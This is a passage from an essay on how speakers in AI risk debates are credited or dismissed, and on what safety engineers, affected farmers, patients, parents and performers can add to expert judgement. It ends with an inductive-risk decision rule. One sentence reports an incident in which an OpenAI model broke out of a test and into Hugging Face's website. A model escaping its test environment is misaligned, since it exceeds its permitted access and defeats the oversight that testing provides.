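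The scoring rules create a less obvious barrier by giving a paper zero on the principle of matching claims to evidence if its claims are "largely qualitative" and lack clear metrics or baselines. A careful study based on interviews with twenty nurses about how patients use a chatbot could get that zero however much it revealed. The code would help an unknown engineer challenge a well-known one, but it would make things harder for researchers who learn about AI's harms by talking to people, unless someone writes separate criteria for qualitative work.

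## How speakers are disqualified in public argument

Public argument lacks the procedures, however imperfect, that research communities use to decide whose work to accept, so a critic can try to disqualify a speaker with one remark about their job, education or friends. Sometimes a laugh is enough to dismiss a speaker. Krueger (2023) recalled in *Facing ai extinction* that when a reporter at a 2023 White House press conference asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone, the press secretary could not help laughing.

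Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy made an early attempt to collect such dismissals in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), under the heading "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias". They argue that there is no clear basis for letting only a few people judge AI risk, and that some of the best-qualified people are among the most worried. Because they wrote the survey to rebut sceptics, most of their examples are attacks on people who warn about AI. But people who warn about AI also try to disqualify their opponents, and Yampolskiy has done so several times.

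### "Has never built an AI system"

One of the survey's examples is a remark by Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, that most people who ask what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards are "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". Another is the view, quoted from the 2018 publication *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, that the opinions that matter are those of the people who build and test AI products.

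Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that people don't need to write code to understand the danger of AI, just as they don't need to work in a laboratory to see that a biological weapon could start a pandemic. They add that coders have blind spots, which have already led to harm. Their argument is good when people are judging whether a kind of harm is possible or how bad it would be, but weaker when they disagree about what a particular system can do, because someone who has built one has a real advantage.

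LeCun's description of the worriers has also become outdated. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

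### Degrees and disciplines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now known for its warnings about superintelligent AI. The Spectator (August 2025) introduced him as "a combative autodidact" and an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write the fan fiction, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and mentioning it mainly invites readers to laugh at him.

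The best reply came from a hostile reviewer, James Ball. *The end is nigh* (Ball, October 2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, but did not treat Yudkowsky as a crank. Ball pointed out that Yudkowsky was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously, that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman has acknowledged his importance. None of this makes Yudkowsky right, but it does show that people who built leading AI companies took him seriously long before most journalists had heard of him.

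Critics also demand degrees selectively. In the undated article *Here are 8 Responsible AI roles*, Women in AI Ethics complains that people who idolise college dropouts such as Altman and Steve Jobs now want to police everyone else's technical credentials. A critic who would accept Altman's view of AI risk even though he has no degree can't consistently reject Yudkowsky's just because he has none either.

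Some people on the safety side object to speakers' disciplines too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the survey, Yampolskiy (2021) complains that AI safety debates give a hearing to "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists. Yampolskiy argues that people with cancer listen to oncologists and feel free to ignore the opinions of lawyers and business executives.

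A rule against psychologists would exclude Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. LeCun's standard would exclude Emily Bender, who, according to TIME, is primarily a linguist and does not consider herself an AI researcher. But linguistics is relevant to systems that produce language, and Bender is also an affiliate professor in the University of Washington's school of computer science, according to In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*. Her co-author Alex Hanna has a doctorate in sociology and used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. The subject of a person's degree is a poor guide to what they have learned since. Women in AI Ethics says that psychologists, philosophers and political scientists have worked on AI alongside engineers since the 1940s.

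Marcus has raised the same kind of objection against others. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubts that people at AI companies know much about the world beyond their technical work, and writes that those who predict a machine takeover seem to know nothing about how war works. The complaint is reasonable because a prediction that machines would defeat humanity depends partly on military questions, though Marcus is not a military specialist either.

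### "Hasn't read the literature"

Yampolskiy also disqualifies many AI researchers. In a passage headed "Wrong Experts", he compares them to a cement expert, who would not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. In another passage, he writes that many commentators seem completely unaware of the research on AI risk and have no excuse for not knowing the main books. Field's survey later gave this complaint some support, finding that many respondents trained in machine learning did not know common safety terms.

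Yampolskiy also says that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best of this literature and remain unconvinced. On that view, anyone who disagrees either has not read enough or is not very sharp, so no sceptic can qualify. He is also inconsistent about majority opinion. He appeals to a broad consensus among AI safety researchers, but when sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that people do not get to vote on the truth.

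The 2023 survey has a similar problem. In the section where they condemn gatekeeping, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also accuse computer scientists of epistemic trespassing when they pronounce on safety. They suggest that safety experts should assess these judgements and that the computer scientists should adjust their confidence accordingly. Ballantyne's work supports some version of this, but the proposal makes safety experts the new gatekeepers. A sceptic could reply that a field's experts are poor judges of whether the field is sound. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote about astrology, which may have experts even though people dispute whether there is anything in it to know.

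### The insiders of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

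Three current Anthropic employees supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

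Many people took a job at an AI lab as proof of knowledge. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) attributed warnings from lab staff to "9 AI Experts". Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that anyone who ignored such experts would have to be a "moron".

The science writer Philip Ball draws the opposite conclusion. His article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) appeared in The New World with a summary saying that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but thinks journalists questioned them too gently. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident where an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's website. Ball objects that anyone could have told that story without inside knowledge.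 He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger where his 10 per cent figure came from.

In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called Coxon a "junior researcher" and suggested that he and Hubinger were mere foot soldiers. But Hubinger leads a team, and Marcus called it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, because he had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. Hinton is too senior for the same complaint, so Ball objected instead that his views on AI consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. Each complaint may be fair by itself, but together they rule out warnings from almost everyone in the industry.

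Ball's questions about evidence are better than the general claim about reliability. Insiders have made plenty of bad predictions, but that makes them less reliable than outsiders only if outsiders have done better. In Todd's scoring, company leaders forecast AI progress better than superforecasters or the public did, but nobody has been able to test whether insiders are good at predicting catastrophe.

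The computer scientist Cal Newport treated distance from the industry as a qualification. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that, like many computer scientists without ties to Silicon Valley, he did not believe agents based on language models could become superintelligent on their own. A decade earlier, the usual complaint about people who feared AI was that they did not build it. The two objections came from different critics, but a speaker can now lose credibility either for having worked on AI or for not having done so.

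Others responded by calling on different experts. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reported security specialists' view that the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic. Collins and Evans's scheme doesn't settle which experts are relevant here, because people first have to agree on whether a model's escape from a test is a problem for alignment researchers, security engineers or both.

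### "Is paid by the industry"

In 2021 Yampolskiy argued that AI companies' staff denied the danger of AI because they had a financial interest in it. He said that people whose shares and careers depend on AI would find it hard to admit that their product might be unsafe, and he compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

By 2026 critics were citing the same money to explain why staff warned of the danger. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) set out another version of the charge, in which frightened voters demand regulation, the biggest companies help to write it, and the rules become too expensive for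 new competitors to enter the market. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company himself, called the episode a "psy op".

If a salary can explain both denial and alarm, it cannot show which is mistaken. A critic needs evidence about the particular speaker. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Musk was answering, offered some. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction had spread Coxon's post in its first minutes, and that these people shared funding networks with the AI companies. Two of the funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic. According to Ough, they would say they invested to help steer the company. Thayer's findings may help explain why the post spread, but they do not show that Coxon was insincere or wrong.

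Coxon answered the charge in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had left before any of his shares there vested (became his to keep). He had worked at the company for four months and would have had to stay for two more. Forlini thought this shielded him from the accusation of profiting from Anthropic's planned sale of shares. The reply is strong regarding Anthropic, but Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. Those shares could rise if his warnings made investors keener on AI in general, or fall if the warnings led to a ban on superintelligence. His finances therefore give little reason to expect him to exaggerate.

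Musk had faced a similar accusation himself. Critics said he raised fears about AI to increase sales or win a technological race. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply in their survey that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the first of these accusations. The donation is some evidence that he was sincere, but someone as rich as Musk could give that much and still have a commercial motive.

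Some critics object to the effects of the warnings without addressing motives. Their objections have no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Marcus believes that talk of extinction attracts billions in investment and so makes the companies more powerful. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who says that such talk can hide present dangers, intentionally or not.

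### "Belongs to a cult"

Critics have compared AI safety to a religion for at least a decade. In a 2017 article, Eray Özkural called several organisations that study AI risk, including MIRI, a cult of irrationality. In September 2026, Newport guessed that the leaders of AI companies see themselves as "prophets" of a new messianic age. Two months later, d'Ancona (2026) appeared under the headline *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. According to Marcus, the New York Times dismissed Yudkowsky and Soares's book by likening it to Scientology.

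Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answered the earlier attacks, some of which also accused MIRI of inventing a danger to make money. They found it odd that anyone trying to get money from the public would spend years researching such an obscure and unintuitive subject. This is a good answer to the accusation of fraud but not to the accusation of being a cult, since cult members may also devote years to an obscure belief without expecting to get rich.

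In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) describes the history of the rationalist community, a movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and aims to improve human reasoning. He says it produced salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this matters now because its former members want the public to trust them on AI. If this history is accurate, agreement among people who learned to think about AI in the same small community counts for less, because they did not reach their conclusions independently. But it does not show that any one of them is wrong about AI.

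### Attacking testimony and attacking an argument

Attacking the speaker instead of the claim is called an ad hominem, and textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Whether it is one depends on whether the speaker is giving testimony or making an argument. Someone giving testimony, such as an employee who reports that colleagues are frightened, asks to be believed on their word. The audience has to rely on that person's honesty, knowledge and access, so evidence about any of these is fair. Someone making an argument gives reasons that others can check. If the reasons are true and the conclusion follows from them, the speaker's education, employer and friends make no difference.

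For example, suppose an employee of a company that sells a medical chatbot says that only one in a thousand of the chatbot's answers is dangerous. The employee's salary is a good reason for caution if the company keeps its tests secret. But if the company publishes the questions and answers, pharmacists can check them, and anyone who has seen the results no longer needs to consider the salary.

Most people cannot judge a technical argument themselves, so for them even a published argument works partly as testimony. This is why interests and credentials appear among Goldman's five sources of evidence. Objecting that an author has no training can therefore be fair from one person and a fallacy from another. A minister who must decide by Friday may reasonably give less weight to a technical paper by someone with no training. A machine learning professor who could read the paper but dismisses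 it for that reason is avoiding the argument. Even a fair attack on testimony only removes a reason to believe the claim and does not show that the claim is false.

Coxon's post makes three claims, and each needs a different test. The first is that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. This is testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and he is qualified to give it because he worked with them. Critics could fairly ask how long he worked there and what he stood to gain, but both questions have reasonable answers. Hubinger, Marks and Benton also confirmed much of what he said. Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction but accepts that Coxon was in a position to report what his colleagues believed.

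The second claim is that these people may be right. Having a job at Anthropic is much weaker evidence for this claim, which depends on how AI will develop and how societies would respond, because no employee has seen either. Hubinger's figure is also testimony unless he explains how he reached it, so Ball was right to ask. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, disputed the figure without attacking Hubinger. It considered the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but credited him with saying clearly what he meant. Readers need the reasoning behind both estimates to choose between them.

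The third claim, that neither company is acting responsibly, is an accusation that documents could support. Forlini complained that Coxon had provided no emails, screenshots or specific incidents, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's objection that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. That is a serious concern, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic had already behaved badly. Critics can make this point without mentioning Coxon's age, politics or shares.

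Yudkowsky's case is different because he and Soares published a book-length argument, and his lack of a degree cannot make that argument unsound. Marcus reviewed the book and criticised a particular step, the account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He found it unconvincing, and has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a machine with the motive and the intelligence to kill every human would do it. Supporters can try to supply one, and the criticism would be just as strong if Yudkowsky had a doctorate.

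His education matters when he asks readers to take a claim on trust, such as a confident statement about what happens inside a language model. Even then, a missing degree is weak evidence about someone who has worked on the subject for decades. Collins and Evans would disregard his fan fiction and ask whether specialists can discuss the subject with him as an equal, and whether he has added anything to their work.

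### Do some groups face more of these attacks?

An article by Women in AI Ethics reports that people from diverse backgrounds "continue to get pushback" from self-proclaimed AI experts. It lists eight jobs in responsible AI, two of them at Anthropic, to show that employers want people without computer science degrees. The list is good evidence that the work needs skills beyond computer science, but the article gives no figures on who gets pushback.

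Nobody appears to have measured whether women, people from ethnic minorities or people outside rich countries face more of these attacks in the AI safety debate. There are a few individual accounts, such as one a woman in a theoretical group gave to Bo and colleagues, but they cannot show how common the problem is. Most of the targets described here are men, but that probably reflects whose warnings became famous. A proper test would compare replies to people with similar credentials and audiences who had made similar claims, counting how often critics questioned the speaker instead of the claim.

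## The case for counting non-technical expertise

Showing that a critic dismissed someone unfairly doesn't show that the person has anything useful to add. People who want non-technical voices in AI safety therefore need a positive case, and they have three main arguments: people in other disciplines know things that AI researchers don't, people who live with a technology have evidence its builders lack, and deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement. Each argument would justify including different people, for different jobs.

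### What safety engineers would add

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. A week later, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report framed safety too narrowly. The 2025 edition defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its definition of a system included the model, interface and content filters, but not the people using them.

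Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering led by Nancy Leveson of MIT that has dealt for decades with accidents in systems that depend on software. In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people, rules and organisations, so nobody can call a model safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Dobbe mainly argues that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component does what its makers intended nearly every time, and engineers can check that by testing the component alone. But a perfectly accurate face recognition system is dangerous if someone wants to use it to persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. AI weather forecasts used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in weather,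 so a bad forecast may cost money without putting anyone in danger.

Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, describes a system without that kind of protection. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. An older model had some of the same software faults but caused no known injuries, because independent hardware shut off the beam. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the new model and relied on the software instead. Operators had also got used to cryptic error messages and pressed a key to carry on. A programmer could have fixed a bug without restoring the hardware or changing the operators' habit.

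A safety engineer working on a medical chatbot would start from an injury, such as a parent giving a child too much painkiller, and work backwards to its possible causes. The chatbot might state the wrong dose, the parent might leave out the child's weight, or the parent might read the dose for one strength of syrup and pour another. The engineer would then look for controls for each cause. For example, the chatbot could refuse to give a dose without a weight and ask the parent to check the strength on the label. The engineer would write requirements for the model only after that. A more accurate model would prevent wrong answers, but it wouldn't stop a parent from pouring the wrong strength of syrup.

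Starting from the injury also affects who is responsible. The 2025 edition discussed "unintended harm" from malfunctions, mostly from the user's point of view. Dobbe answers that once developers know a model makes a certain kind of mistake, they can foresee the harm and should have to prevent it.

Narrow expertise has caused harm in other industries too. In September 2023 the British government announced that it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They pointed out that engineers had designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, which left women much more likely to die in crashes. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, had not made sure that the devices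 worked on dark skin, and during the Covid pandemic the devices failed to detect dangerously low oxygen levels. The American task force also relied on too narrow a range of expertise when it asked engineers to solve an economic problem.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than Vallor and Luger draw. Engineers could have found the oximeter's fault without a philosopher's help by testing it on more people. They lacked a reason to look, which someone from another field may supply. System safety is a kind of engineering, so Dobbe's argument mainly widens the range of technical experts. Psychologists and management specialists also count, because tired operators and rushed managers are among the causes of accidents.

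The argument is weakest for dangers that depend little on where a model is used. A model that could help a novice make a virus is dangerous in almost any setting, and the company needs people who can test the model and discover this before anyone designs a system around it. Safety engineers also work best when they know what a machine is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Dobbe accepts this and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that safety-critical work may need simpler, specialised models. That may be good advice for a hospital or a cockpit, but it gives little help to a government whose citizens already use general-purpose chatbots.

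### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Unlike safety engineers, the Cumbrian hill farmers whom Collins and Evans counted as experience-based experts had no textbooks or university posts. When fallout from Chernobyl reached their land in May 1986, government scientists first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst areas, and scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. The government then kept it in place indefinitely over a smaller area and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Across the United Kingdom, the restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

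Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992). He found that the scientists had used a model based on the wrong type of soil. In alkaline clay, radioactive caesium binds to the soil and plants can't absorb it, so sheep would have eaten contaminated grass once and then recovered. But the fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up again and the sheep kept eating contaminated grass.

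The farmers didn't know this chemistry either, and in Wynne's account none of them predicted how long the ban would last. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about it and had warned the government, but that an official advisory system dominated by physical scientists had ignored them. The mistake about the soil therefore supports consulting more disciplines rather than consulting farmers.

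The farmers knew about sheep. To test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would lock up the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers said that sheep used to the open fell would lose condition in pens and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. One farmer said the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days", because hill farms never have enough valley grass, and using it up would harm the next year's lambs too. Another was astonished to hear an official suggest straw as fodder.

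The farmers' knowledge of sheep did not make them experts on where the caesium had come from. Many blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists rejected this because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137. Old material from Sellafield typically contains about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while Chernobyl's fresh fallout contained only twice as much. The scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, but they did so because they remembered earlier secrecy and saw on the map that the contamination lay around Sellafield. Those who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong.

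The farmers' knowledge had little effect beyond confirming, too late, why the bentonite trial had failed. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book of similar local studies, concluded that people had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to get reliable information. Even if that is true, a farmer who is confused about isotopes can still be the best person to ask about penning sheep.

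### AIDS activists and drug trials

American AIDS activists achieved far more, as the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) describes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*. In the 1980s, researchers testing AIDS drugs wanted clean data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other medicines or whose test results fell outside a set range. They sometimes threatened to expel participants who took anything else during the trial.

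Activists knew how patients were responding to the trial rules. Some people with a fatal disease lied to get into trials and cheated once they were in. Others put off treatment to stay eligible for something better. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already taken a different one. "The idea of clean data terrifies me," he said. The rules were meant to keep the data clean, but they gave patients reasons to corrupt it, and a researcher who saw only the paperwork might never have found out.

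The activists also learned the science. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for fellow activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but later considered Harrington an important contributor. In Collins and Evans's terms, the activists added interactional expertise to the experience they already had. They also found allies. Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor of medicine, had distinguished in 1983 between "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clear answer, and "pragmatic" trials, which allow for the varied conditions of ordinary medical practice. The activists supported pragmatic trials.

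They won broader entry rules for trials, more varied participants and permission for patients to take other medicines while enrolled. They also became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs. They achieved this through protest as well as argument. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the drug regulator's headquarters in 1988, and as many did so at the National Institutes of Health in 1990.

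Epstein's activists may have succeeded partly because they stopped being laypeople, since researchers started listening to them properly once they could discuss virology. But they knew from experience that patients were cheating, which they could not have learned by studying virology.

Representation was a more serious difficulty. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one admitted, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Some of them later came to support the stricter trials they had attacked, and others accused them of losing touch with patients. Anyone who invites "affected people" to advise on AI will face the same problem. Almost everybody now has some experience of AI, so experience can justify a place on a panel only when it is relevant to a particular question (otherwise Collins and Evans's problem of extension returns).

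### Parents before the Senate

Three parents testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, spoke about her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide that April, aged 16. In his written statement, also titled *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), Raine said that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide. The third parent, a mother from Texas, testified as Jane Doe. Her son had survived and was living in a residential treatment centre.

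They could tell senators things that a test of a model would not reveal. Garcia said that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him it was not human or that he should talk to a person, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. Doe had set time limits and parental controls and kept her son off social media, but she learned of the conversations only by searching his phone. She also said that when the family sued, the company argued that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that sent disputes to private arbitration and limited the company's liability to $100.

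Doe asked Congress for safety testing and outside certification of AI products before release. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), Raine said that companies should not be able to use fine print to hide evidence of harm to children.

Companies reacted quickly. Just before the hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect minors and to let parents set "blackout hours", according to FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. Afterwards, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI said they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer, NPR reported in *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025). That autumn, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

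Congress moved more slowly. The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, sponsored the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The parents wrote to committee leaders in support of tough rules, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Judiciary Committee had approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, with parents watching. By August a Senate committee had advanced four more proposals on children's online safety, and the House had passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation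 Clears Panel*.

States went further. In September 2026 California passed a law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers in the state will also have to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, which is close to what Doe had asked for. New York followed in October with a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy. The ban takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

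Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits families' testimony with driving the Judiciary Committee's vote. That is plausible, but lawsuits, news coverage and an election year also pushed the committee in that direction. The parents also had less control over the wording of legislation than over the agenda. OpenAI supported the California law, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

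### What a parent's testimony can establish

Testimony of this kind can show that a harm occurs and how it happens, especially when the family has the conversations and others can read them, but it cannot show how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate does not show how many of them the product harmed or helped.

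Testimony also can't establish what caused a death. A teenager who is already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so deaths among heavy users would occur even if chatbots made no difference. To find out whether chatbots contribute, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar teenagers who didn't use them. The logs in a single case may still be damning, because a company can be at fault for how its product answered a child in crisis even if a better answer would not have saved the child. Besides the parents, the subcommittee sensibly heard from Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for children.

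How much these gaps matter depends on the remedy. Requiring a chatbot to say that it is not human burdens almost no one, so a few well-documented cases are enough to justify it. Banning companion chatbots for every minor could take something useful away from millions of them, so lawmakers need to know how many benefit. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills, warned against "moral panic" and asked for safeguards aimed at documented harms. Civil liberties groups called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Parents can explain why a rule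 is needed, but drafting one that separates a friendly answer from a manipulative one takes lawyers, psychologists and engineers.

### Performers and copied voices

Performers have seen a different harm firsthand. In 2023 the voice actor Paul Lehrman heard an AI chatbot on a podcast answering questions in what seemed to be his voice. He and another actor, Linnea Sage, had sold recordings to anonymous clients online, who said the recordings were for academic research and radio test scripts. The two actors sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their federal claims but let their claims under New York law go ahead. An engineer could explain how to clone a voice from a recording, while the actors could explain how someone might get the recording, what the seller thought they were agreeing to, and what work they stood to lose.

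The singer FKA twigs told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that she had trained an AI version of herself to speak to fans and journalists in several languages. She objected to other people using her voice without permission but didn't ask senators to ban the technology, and new rules have mostly followed that distinction. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA ended its 2023 strike with a contract that requires studios to get performers' consent for digital replicas and pay for them. In 2024 Tennessee extended its protection of people's likenesses to AI imitations of their voices, and California restricted contracts that sign away a performer's digital replica. Senators introduced a national bill, the NO FAKES Act, in July 2024 and again in 2025.

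Performers can be mistaken about causes too. In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down OpenAI's invitation to provide a voice for ChatGPT, said that one of its voices sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said that it belonged to another actress, whom the company had hired before approaching Johansson. Johansson knew firsthand that she had refused and was well placed to judge the resemblance, but she had no way of knowing whose recordings the company had used.

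### How much evidence is enough

Even complete evidence about a harm would not settle whether a company should release a product that might cause it. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a similar judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They would want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim is called inductive risk.

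The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is correct.

Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions made long before anyone states a conclusion. Different groups of pathologists counted different numbers of cancers on the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Calling every doubtful growth a cancer risks needless regulation, while calling them all harmless risks people's health. AI evaluators make similar choices when they classify a model's false answer as an error or a deception. Douglas later limited the role of values,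 arguing that they may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never count as evidence themselves. Fear of a deadly outcome can therefore justify demanding stronger proof of safety, but it is no evidence that the outcome is likely.

A simple rule makes the role of values explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm (holding back a safe system) and *M* the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous one). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Holding the system back then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Holding back is the cheaper choice when

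*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

People should treat a system as dangerous when the probability of danger exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed danger. The table applies this rule to a system with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, with the harm from a false alarm set at one unit.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of releasing | Cheaper choice |
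|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | Release |
| 19 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Hold back |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, it should be held back only if a miss (releasing a dangerous system) is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm (holding back a safe one). Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should therefore release the system, and someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad should hold it back, even if they agree on every test result. More machine learning expertise won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about how bad each mistake would be.

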